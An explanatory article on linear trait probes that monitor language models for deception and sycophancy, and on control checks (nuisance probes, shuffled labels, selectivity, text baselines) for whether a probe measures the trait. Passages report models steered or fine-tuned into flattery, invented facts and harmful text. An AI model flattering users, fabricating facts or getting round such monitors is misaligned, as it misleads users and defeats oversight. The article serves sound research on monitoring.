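# Control probes on nuisance features as a check on trait probes

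## What is a trait probe, and what does its accuracy measure?

A trait probe is a small classifier that predicts, from the numbers inside a language model as it runs, whether the model is showing some trait, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or awareness that it is being tested. Developers cannot always take a model's text at face value, and Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that a probe costs a fraction as much to run as a second model used as a monitor. However, a probe trained on examples of sycophancy may learn to detect something that merely accompanies it, such as long answers. One check is to train a second probe, called a nuisance control probe, in the same way on a label other than the trait, such as prompt length, and compare the two. The check has no settled name,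 and it appears in the literature as control tasks, nuisance sensitivity, format deconfounding and confounder tests.

### From a prompt to an activation

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with public weights, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from other tokens, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds both results to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

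$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is a token's activation at layer $\ell$. In chat models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the fortieth token can hold information about only the first forty.

A prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty activations at every layer, but a classifier needs a single vector. Researchers either take the activation at the last token or average the activations over many tokens. This step is called pooling, and the best method depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Last-token probes did best for sycophancy, where the sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final word. Averaging did best for high-stakes conversations,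 where the evidence is spread throughout the text.

They also had to decide which tokens to pool. In their deception data, the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, described the assistant as honest in half the examples and deceptive in the rest. A probe on those tokens could have separated the two halves by the word "honest" or "deceptive" alone, so they pooled only the tokens of the assistant's answer, which were identical in both halves. Any difference the probe detected must have reached the answer tokens from the system prompt through attention.

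### Fitting a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers. The instrument has parameters of its own to train, and the model under study stays as it was. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation $h$ and adds a constant:

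$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector of weights $w$ is the probe's direction. A high score $s$ means that the activation lies far along that direction.

There are two common ways to find $w$. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the labels of the training examples most probable. With $y_i = 1$ for examples that show the trait and $y_i = 0$ for the rest, it minimises

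$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where the last term penalises large weights, so that the probe has less freedom to fit accidents of the sample.

The other way needs no search at all. Take the average activation of the examples with the trait, $\mu^+$, and subtract the average of those without it, $\mu^-$:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

A cut-off halfway between the two averages then turns scores into classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe and describe a case in which it finds a different direction from logistic regression. Suppose a model has one direction for truth and another, not at right angles to it, for a feature such as sentence length. If length varies independently of truth, it averages out, and the difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction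 tilted away from it, because the tilt cancels the effect of length on the score. The tilted direction may classify better even though it is a less accurate estimate of the model's truth direction.

Averaging cancels out length when both classes have the same mix of lengths. If the true statements in the dataset are longer on average than the false ones, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ also includes the difference in length, and the formula does not separate it from the difference in truth.

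### Accuracy, AUROC and held-out prompts

Suppose that a sycophancy probe gives these scores to a model's answers to ten prompts:

| Answers | Probe scores |
|---|---|
| Five sycophantic | 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 |
| Five candid | 0.6, −0.2, −0.7, −1.1, −1.8 |

With a cut-off at zero, the probe misses one sycophantic answer (−0.4) and wrongly flags one non-sycophantic answer (0.6). It classifies eight of the ten answers correctly, so its accuracy is 80%.

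AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic answer scores above a randomly chosen candid one. It needs no cut-off. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five answers of each kind make 25 pairs. The three highest sycophantic scores exceed all five candid ones, 0.3 exceeds four of them, and −0.4 exceeds three. The sycophantic answer therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

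Accuracy can change while AUROC stays the same. Adding 3 to every score, for example, puts all ten answers above zero and lowers accuracy to 50%, but it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Scores can shift like this when someone applies a probe to a new dataset, or to a model that has changed since the probe was trained. Bajwa and Poesio report AUROC partly because no single cut-off is comparable across fitting methods or datasets. However, a user can't tell from a good AUROC which score should trigger an alarm.

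These figures would be worthless if the ten prompts had been used to fit the probe, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always split ten points perfectly, whatever their labels. So researchers hold out part of the data, fit the probe on the rest and test it on the held-out part. Bajwa and Poesio held out 20% of their deception data, and three of their five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on it. When they pooled two deception datasets from other sources, the best probe reached 0.722. A held-out split guards against memorising individual examples, but it shares the peculiarities of the dataset it came from.

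### Persona vectors

A well-known set of trait directions comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). It focuses on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (make up facts). The method starts with only a trait's name and a plain-language description of it.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the steps. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one designed to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study then produces answers under both kinds of prompt. For each answer $i$, the researchers average the activations at layer $\ell$ over the answer's tokens, which gives one vector $a_\ell^{(i)}$. The persona vector is the difference of means between the answers that show the trait, $S^+$, and those that do not, $S^-$:

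$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

The method uses a modest amount of data. *Persona Matters* (2026), a later study using the same recipe, used five versions of each instruction and twenty questions per trait. It kept an answer only if a second model scored it at least 50 out of 100 on both the intended trait and coherence. No step needs hand-labelling, so the method scales easily. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a version of it to 240 traits.

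Anthropic claims several uses for the result. One is steering: adding the vector, times some strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations while it writes,

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

and watching whether its behaviour changes. Steering with the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and steering with the hallucination vector produced invented facts. Lambert describes the gradation for evil: at a strength of 0.5 the advice becomes slightly less ethical, and at 2.5 the model writes extreme and harmful text.

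A persona vector can also be used for monitoring. The projection of an activation onto the vector, $v_\ell \cdot h_\ell$, serves as a score, and used this way the vector is a trait probe. When computed at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, the score predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

The remaining uses concern fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common form that takes little compute. It keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. Fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, changes the activations that a probe reads.

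Fine-tuning can alter a model's character in unplanned ways. Anthropic found that training on wrong answers to maths questions made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Persona vectors partly predicted such shifts. The researchers searched a large collection of real chatbot conversations for the samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector, and training on those samples induced the most sycophancy. They could also limit a shift by steering the model towards the bad trait during training, which reduced the pressure on the model itself to change in that direction. These results are Anthropic's own and come from two fairly small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

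### Three claims behind one number

Three claims about a trait probe need different evidence: that a probe can read the trait from the activations, that the probe's direction measures the trait and not something correlated with it, and that the model uses this direction when it acts. A high score on held-out prompts is therefore not enough to establish all three.

Accuracy is fairly direct evidence of readability, at least for data like the test data. But readability depends more on how information is arranged than on how much there is. Alain and Bengio note that a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, because the layers had rearranged the existing information so that a weighted sum could pick it out. A rise in accuracy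 after fine-tuning may likewise mean that the model has rearranged old information without learning anything new about the trait.

It is much harder to establish whether the direction measures the trait itself. Marks and Tegmark warn that earlier truth probes, which failed on sentences containing "not", may have found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data contain such a feature. Sycophantic replies echo the user's belief, but so do 29% of the candid replies, in which the user happened to be right. A probe that detected only the echo would classify every sycophantic reply and 71% of the candid ones correctly, for an accuracy of about 85% on balanced classes. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.976 on held-out replies, compared with about 0.855 for the echo alone, so it detected something besides the echo. It is unknown how much of its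 score still came from the echo, and Bajwa and Poesio list the missing check among their limitations.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that researchers fit the probe after the model has been trained, and that nothing in the procedure connects what the probe finds with what the model outputs. Steering is one way to test that connection. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) found personality directions in Llama 3.3 70B that worked well as probes but had limited influence on open-ended text. Even successful steering does not prove that a direction represents only the intended trait, because a direction that mixes flattery with length could make answers both more flattering and longer.

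A nuisance control probe helps check whether the trait probe's direction measures the trait. Researchers fit it on the same model and layer as the trait probe, with the same pooling, sample size and fitting method. They change only the labels, which might record whether the prompt is longer than fifty tokens or whether it is a question or a command. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a sycophancy probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90. If the probes for length and sentence form start near 0.80 and rise as much, it is more likely that many properties, including sycophancy, have become easier to decode. If their AUROCs don't change, a change specific to sycophancy becomes more plausible, though an unlabeled nuisance feature could still explain the rise. Neither result shows whether the model uses the direction when it answers.

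## Why does high accuracy not show that a probe measures the trait?

A sycophancy probe can classify held-out replies accurately without measuring sycophancy. The probe may have enough capacity to learn the labels by itself. A simple word count may predict the labels as well as a language model's activations do. Or another property may have been correlated with sycophancy in the training data, so that the probe responds to both. Researchers have a control for each of these problems, but a probe that passes the controls for memorisation and wording can still respond to a correlated property.

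### Learning the labels without the model

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights. Suppose a researcher collects 200 replies, tosses a coin for each, and looks for weights that give every "heads" reply a score of 1 and every "tails" reply a score of −1:

$$w \cdot h_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 200$$

These are 200 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. If no activation in the sample is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have infinitely many solutions for every possible sequence of coin tosses. This condition nearly always holds when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. So the probe can classify all 200 training replies correctly even though the labels are random.

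A probe that has memorized coin tosses does no better than chance on held-out replies, because the tosses for new replies are unrelated to the old ones. In a shuffled-label control, which makes this check explicit, the researcher randomly permutes the training labels, fits the probe again and tests it on held-out examples with their true labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for emotions reached 63.6% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 10.6% when trained on shuffled ones. Guessing gives 10%.

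Passing this control is reassuring but easy, because shuffling destroys every regularity in the labels, including those a probe could learn with little help from the model. For example, "the" is nearly always an article in English, so a probe that recognises "the" from its activation and has memorised its label will do well on new sentences, even if the model represents nothing about articles as such.

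Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a random-label control that keeps this kind of regularity. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that produces a vector for each word in the light of its sentence. One of their tasks was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. For the control, they gave each word $v$ in the vocabulary a random tag $C(v)$ and used that tag wherever the word occurred:

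$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \big(C(x_1), \dots, C(x_n)\big)$$

"Dog" might get tag 12 and "ran" tag 31 in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags with the same frequencies as the real ones to keep the balance of labels similar. ELMo's training has no connection with the tag assignment $C$, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word from its vector and memorising that word's tag. The memorised tags also work on held-out sentences, because these mostly contain the same words. A probe's highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

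Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, which pass the vector through one or two hidden layers (1,000 units each by default) and so can draw curved boundaries between classes.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
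| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three default probes score within 0.1 points of one another on the real task, but the multilayer probes score more than 20 points higher than the linear one on random tags. Someone who chose a probe by accuracy alone would pick a multilayer perceptron, and its 97.3% accuracy would be weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe can learn almost any assignment of tags to words. The linear probe's accuracy is better evidence because it learns random tags less well, but it still gets 71% of them right.

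Most of the extra capacity was unnecessary. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help much. In probes with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

The other task was to predict which word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A one-layer perceptron scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% and 82.4%. However, the perceptrons were still the most accurate probes on this task after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity.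 ELMo may therefore hold grammatical information that a bilinear probe cannot extract, and a researcher who only maximised selectivity would miss it.

The two probe types also made different errors. The perceptron often tagged singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of plurality and of being a name separately, then combined them. If so, an expressive probe can construct a category from parts that the model never combined. This would be a serious problem for a trait probe, because a perceptron could assemble "sycophancy" from agreement and praise in a model that has no representation of sycophancy.

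Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang reproduced this with linear probes. They also probed a network of the same general type as ELMo but with random weights, which takes ELMo's initial word vectors as input and has learned nothing about context.

| Source of the vectors | Real tags (%) | Selectivity |
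|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. As an alternative hypothesis, Hewitt and Liang propose that the first layer, which is closer to the input, makes it easier to tell which word a vector stands for, and that the probe uses this to guess the tag. A similar problem could affect comparisons of a trait probe before and after fine-tuning, because memorising could be easier from one set of activations than from the other.

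Trait labels apply to whole replies, so giving each word a random tag doesn't directly test a trait probe. But the same problem arises wherever a dataset reuses material. Suppose a deception dataset contains forty scenarios, each in many versions, and every scenario is always deceptive or always honest. A random split puts versions of the same scenario in both the training and test sets, so a probe can pass the test by recognising scenarios. To measure how well it can do this, a researcher could give each scenario a random label, shared by all its versions, and refit the probe.

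### Untrained models and information measures

The untrained network in the table is a common control. It keeps the text, labels and probe the same, but replaces the model with one of the same or similar design whose weights are random. Hewitt and Liang report that when Zhang and Bowman used this control in 2018, the untrained network gave nearly the same tagging accuracy as a trained one, and the trained network was clearly more accurate only when the probe had fewer training examples. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe with enough examples can still recognise the words.

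In part-of-speech tagging, a probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the random-weights baseline. That comparison alone would suggest that the layer adds almost nothing. But the probe's selectivity is much higher than the baseline's, which suggests that it relies less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the test data. They examined 17 datasets that researchers use to probe for grammar and meaning, and counted the test items that had occurred in training with only one label. These made up 98% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset. After they removed these items, a linear probe on the language model BERT lost 15% of its accuracy, falling to 81.6%, while the same probe on a copy of BERT with random weights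 lost 72%, falling to 17.4%. The linear probe's accuracy thus distinguished the trained model from the untrained one once memorizing labels no longer helped. On a pronoun dataset, however, the probe scored about 50% with either model.

A more basic objection comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, who reject the idea that a good probe should be a weak one. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

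$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal probe reads it. A real probe leaves at least that much uncertainty, so its result is a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, and deliberately weakening it only makes the estimate worse. On this view, "the activation encodes the label" and "the probe learned the task" are not competing explanations.

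Pimentel and colleagues keep Hewitt and Liang's idea of a comparison but apply it to the activations and leave the labels alone. A control function $c$ removes something from the activation, for example everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the information lost in the process:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Most of the information needed for tagging is in the words themselves. One study of eleven languages compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context. BERT gave a higher estimate of the information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. For labelling grammatical relations, its estimate was higher in every language analysed, but by at most 12%.

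Pimentel and colleagues also prove that the activations contain no more information about a label than the sentence does and, under a mild assumption, exactly as much. Their own measure, mutual information, therefore can't show how easily a simple classifier can read the label from the activations. They acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction". Until it has one, using only linear probes is a rough test of ease, and Hewitt and Liang's control shows how rough it is. The practical disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random.

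Voita and Titov proposed yet another measure in 2020, the description length. Ray Choudhury and Kalra explain it as a sum of two costs, one for the probe's errors and one for its complexity. For a simple probe with $p$ weights and a large number $n$ of examples, it is roughly

$$L \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid h_i) + \frac{p}{2}\log n$$

so a probe that needs more weights to fit the labels pays for them. By this measure, trained ELMo came out well ahead of random weights even where the accuracies were nearly equal. Ray Choudhury and Kalra object that the complexity term depends only on $p$ and $n$, which are the same for both networks. They limit the objection to large datasets, where the approximation holds. Many trait datasets contain only a few hundred examples, and description length may be more useful there.

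### Reading the label from the text

A probe may have learned a pattern that carries over to new replies but has nothing to do with the model's inner workings. If half the sycophantic replies in a dataset begin with "You're absolutely right", a program can find those replies by searching for the phrase. A text-only baseline measures how well such clues alone predict the trait label. The researcher trains the same kind of classifier on the same split of the data, but uses numerical features of the text instead of activations.

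The usual choice is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It represents a text by one number per word in the vocabulary. In a common form, the number for word $v$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{count}(v, d) \times \log\frac{n}{n_v}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $n_v$ the number of texts that contain the word. Words that occur everywhere, such as "the", count for little, and rare words count for more. The method ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same numbers.

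The baseline can be refined in several ways, and it is useful to try more than one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses four baselines: single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters within words, and the number of characters alone. The character sequences gave the best baseline. They let a classifier connect "flatter", "flattery" and "flattered", which count as three unrelated entries in a word list. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from activations whether a model will succeed at a task, includes a simple length baseline, a classifier whose only input is the number of words in the prompt.

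For sycophancy, a text-only baseline can predict the label almost as well as a probe, which the probe's AUROC alone would not show. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts from the replies of Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, gave an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on questions of opinion. Probes on the model's activations scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, word counts gave 0.88 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher.

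Pimentel and colleagues proved that activations cannot hold more information than the full text the model read, so the remaining gap must have another explanation. There are two possibilities. The model may have combined the words in ways that a word count cannot. Or the reply's activations may carry information from the user's message, which the text classifier never received because it used only the reply. A fairer baseline would receive both the message and the reply.

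Activations sometimes clearly outperform text alone. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for scores from activations and 0.83 for text-only classifiers. Counting words goes wrong on phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. A text classifier also needs many training examples, because each word is a separate feature. In the paper's toxicity results, word counts reached 0.836 with 500 training labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. If the text classifier gets too few examples, the probe looks more impressive than it should.

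The emotion study gives a sense of proportion, since it puts several controls in one table:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6 |
| Probe on the model's input vectors, before the first layer | 54.5 |
| Best probe, layer 11 | 63.6 |

The probe's accuracy is 53 points above the shuffled-label baseline but 9 points above a classifier that uses word counts. The network's layers therefore account for at most 9 points of the probe's advantage, since the rest can be obtained from the words of the text alone. The same study includes a classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class average, a method similar to the difference of means. At the selected layer, it scored 52.1%, slightly below the word-count classifier.

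Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ran a shuffled-label control, a lexical control and a random-projection control. They asked five open models how much responsibility or blame a character in a short story deserved, and trained linear probes to predict five facts about the character: whether the character acted intentionally, acted freely, could have known the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so. For the stories built from templates, they grouped the data into eight types of scenario and always tested a probe on a type absent from its training data. This avoids the problem of recurring scenarios described above.

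The lexical control used sequences of three to five characters from the story. For the random projection, Yu and colleagues multiplied each activation by a random matrix, which reduced thousands of numbers to 64 random mixtures, and trained the probe on the mixtures. A strong signal tends to remain in the mixtures because each one contains a little of every original number. They therefore call the projection a comparison with a compressed representation and warn against treating it as a chance baseline.

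Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% balanced accuracy, which is chance. The real probes beat them in all five models, so this control alone would not have revealed a problem in any of them. The real probes also generally beat the 64 mixtures, and their scores for intention and duty were close to 90% in the larger models. They beat the lexical control less consistently, leading across most layers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B but not in every model and layer.

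The main probes also had more information than the lexical control. They read the activation from which the model produces its verdict, after it has written out its reasoning, while the lexical control had only the story. If the model had written "she did it on purpose", a probe might pick that up and the lexical control could not. Yu and colleagues also trained probes at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Balanced accuracy there averaged 73.8%, against 71.1% at the later position, so most of the signal does not come from the reasoning.

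When a text-only baseline is also highly accurate, we cannot infer from a probe's high accuracy that the model represents the trait internally. The baseline does not prove that the probe relies on wording, however, because sycophancy appears in the text and the model might also represent it internally.

### A nuisance correlated with the trait

A sycophancy probe that passes these controls may still respond to a property that happened to correlate with sycophancy in the training data. A small calculation shows how this happens.

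Let $T$ be 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for a candid one, and let $N$ be 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one. Assume that the model represents the two properties by adding a vector for each:

$$h = T a + N b + \varepsilon$$

The vector $a$ is the model's direction for sycophancy, $b$ is its direction for length, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero in both classes. Suppose that $T$ and $N$ match with probability $r$ in each class. With $r = 0.9$, 90% of the sycophantic replies are long and 90% of the candid ones are short.

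The average activation of the sycophantic replies contains all of $a$ and a share $r$ of $b$. The average of the candid replies contains none of $a$ and a share $1-r$ of $b$. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference-of-means probe:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^- = (a + r\,b) - (1-r)\,b = a + (2r-1)\,b$$

If long replies are equally common in both classes, $r = 0.5$ and the probe's direction is exactly $a$. At $r = 0.9$, the direction is $a + 0.8\,b$. More data does not remove the $0.8\,b$ term, because it comes from the correlation between reply length and class, not from sampling error.

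The score is $w \cdot h$, so changing only the trait moves it by $w \cdot a$, and changing only the nuisance by $w \cdot b$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, then $w \cdot a = 1$ and $w \cdot b = 2r - 1 = 0.8$. Making a candid reply longer therefore raises its sycophancy score 80% as much as making it sycophantic would.

These are convenient assumptions, and relaxing them can make matters worse. If the model represents length twice as strongly, so that $b$ has length 2, then $w \cdot b = 0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$, and the "sycophancy" probe responds more than three times as strongly to length as to sycophancy. If the two directions have length 1 but overlap, with $a \cdot b = c$, the ratio of the two movements is

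$$\frac{w \cdot b}{w \cdot a} = \frac{c + (2r-1)}{1 + (2r-1)\,c}$$

This is still $c$ with perfectly balanced data. Balancing the data gives the probe the right direction, but the nuisance still changes the score if the nuisance direction points partly the same way.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) simulated activations of this kind in 256 dimensions. When the trait and nuisance directions were at right angles, flipping the nuisance moved the score by about 0.75 of the gap between the classes at $r = 0.9$, and by about zero at $r = 0.5$. Difference of means, logistic regression and a third linear method gave similar results, so the problem is not specific to one method. When Klein balanced the data and made the directions overlap, the probes' response to the nuisance grew steeply, but their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

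That last figure is the heart of the problem. The scores that the probe $w = a + 0.8\,b$ gives in the simple case, before noise and with as many sycophantic replies as candid ones, show why AUROC barely reacts:

| Reply | Share of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and long | 45% | 1.8 |
| Sycophantic and short | 5% | 1.0 |
| Candid and long | 5% | 0.8 |
| Candid and short | 45% | 0.0 |

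Every sycophantic reply scores above every candid one, so the AUROC is 1. Klein generalizes the argument with two scores, $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, where $0 < \alpha < 1$. Under $s_2$, an example with the trait scores at least 1, and an example without it scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only $s_2$ changes when the nuisance changes and the trait does not. A test that measures only how well a score separates the two classes cannot distinguish $s_1$ from $s_2$.

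The condition $\alpha < 1$ has little effect on the AUROC. Suppose the probe responds 3.2 times as strongly to length as to sycophancy. It then wrongly scores long candid replies above short sycophantic ones. But only 10% of sycophantic replies are short and only 10% of candid replies are long, so this error affects 1% of the pairs, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.99. Even a score based only on length would reach 0.90 on these data, or on a held-out split of them.

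Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data contain a real example of such a correlation, in which the nuisance is the echo of the user's belief. Here the factor $2r-1$ is replaced by the difference between the echo's frequencies in the two classes, $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$. Under the same simple assumptions, a difference-of-means probe trained on these replies would have the direction $a + 0.71\,b$, where $b$ now stands for the echo.

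The earlier controls miss this fault. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with both sycophancy and the echo, so a clean probe and a contaminated one both fall to chance. Selectivity misses it too, because the random-label control measures how easily a type of probe can memorise arbitrary labels from a set of activations, which does not depend on which properties the real labels correlate with.

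A text-only baseline that uses the reply's word counts cannot detect whether the reply echoes the user, because that depends on both messages. The baseline could therefore stay near chance while the probe did well. The researcher would correctly conclude that the model represents something beyond the wording, but it might be the echo rather than sycophancy. If the baseline scored highly instead, the researcher would learn that the words predict the label, but not whether they do so through sycophancy or through the nuisance feature. Comparing against an untrained model doesn't solve this problem, because a trained model may have learned to represent the nuisance feature as well as the trait.

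None of these controls records $N$. A researcher who labels each reply for the echo as well as for sycophancy can distinguish the two scores. Among candid replies, $s_1$ has the same value whether or not the reply echoes the user, while $s_2$ is higher by $\alpha$ when it does. But the researcher has to think of each nuisance first, since labels for echoes don't show how a probe responds to length.

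The labels also need suitable data. A control probe for length, trained on the correlated replies from the length example, would also pick up sycophancy, just as the sycophancy probe picks up length. Its difference of means is $b + (2r-1)\,a$, so at $r = 0.9$ the length probe has the direction $b + 0.8\,a$ and the sycophancy probe $a + 0.8\,b$. The cosine between them is $1.6/1.64$, or about 0.98, so both probes would seem to detect the same property, although the model's own directions for the two properties are at right angles. To separate them, the researcher needs enough replies that don't follow the correlation between sycophancy and length.

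## How is a nuisance control probe built and read?

A researcher who has enough replies in which length and sycophancy don't go together must also match the length and sycophancy probes on amount of data, choice of layer and difficulty of labels. Otherwise any of these may cause a difference in accuracy.

### Choosing and labelling the nuisances

Nuisances usually come from how a dataset was built. If one system prompt asks for flattery and another for candour, the flattering replies may also be longer and contain more exclamation marks. If the trait examples come from a benchmark and the others from real chats, format and topic will differ too. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to look for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The paper's declared nuisances include token count, the shares of digits and punctuation, vocabulary variety and short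 character sequences. It is best to fix such a list before seeing any results, because a researcher with enough nuisances to choose from can find a few that make the trait probe look good.

Some nuisance features, such as the length of the answer, don't appear in the prompt. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict the length of a model's answer from the last token of the prompt. A sycophancy probe at that token might therefore detect that a long answer is coming rather than sycophancy.

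A quick first test is to measure how well the nuisance feature alone predicts the trait label. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that length alone separated test questions from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.595, and harmful from harmless instructions with 0.799, so length is a much more serious rival explanation for the second dataset. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a programming task. Prompt length gave an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations.

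A nuisance that doesn't predict the trait is still useful, since it shows how accurately a probe can read an ordinary property of the text. Common choices include:

| Nuisance | Possible label | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Above or below a cut-off, counted in the model's own tokens | Many texts lie close to a cut-off at the median |
| Sentence form | Question or command, without the final punctuation | The question is often the longer of the two |
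| Parse-tree depth | Deep or shallow, according to an automatic parser | Depth rises with length, and parsers make mistakes |
| Format | Multiple choice or free text | The last token often differs between formats |
| Topic | Medicine or law, for example | A few words give the topic away |

The length and depth labels go back to Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, who probed networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They sorted sentences by length into six bins of equal width. For parse-tree depth, they used eight classes, from 5 to 12, where depth is the number of levels of nested phrases from the whole sentence down to its most deeply nested word.

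Longer sentences tend to be deeper, so a depth probe could succeed by detecting length. Conneau and colleagues therefore chose sentences so that depth did not correlate with length, including one of 22 tokens with a depth of only 5. To check this, they trained a classifier on sentence length alone. It predicted depth with 18.1% accuracy, compared with 17.9% for always guessing the most common class.

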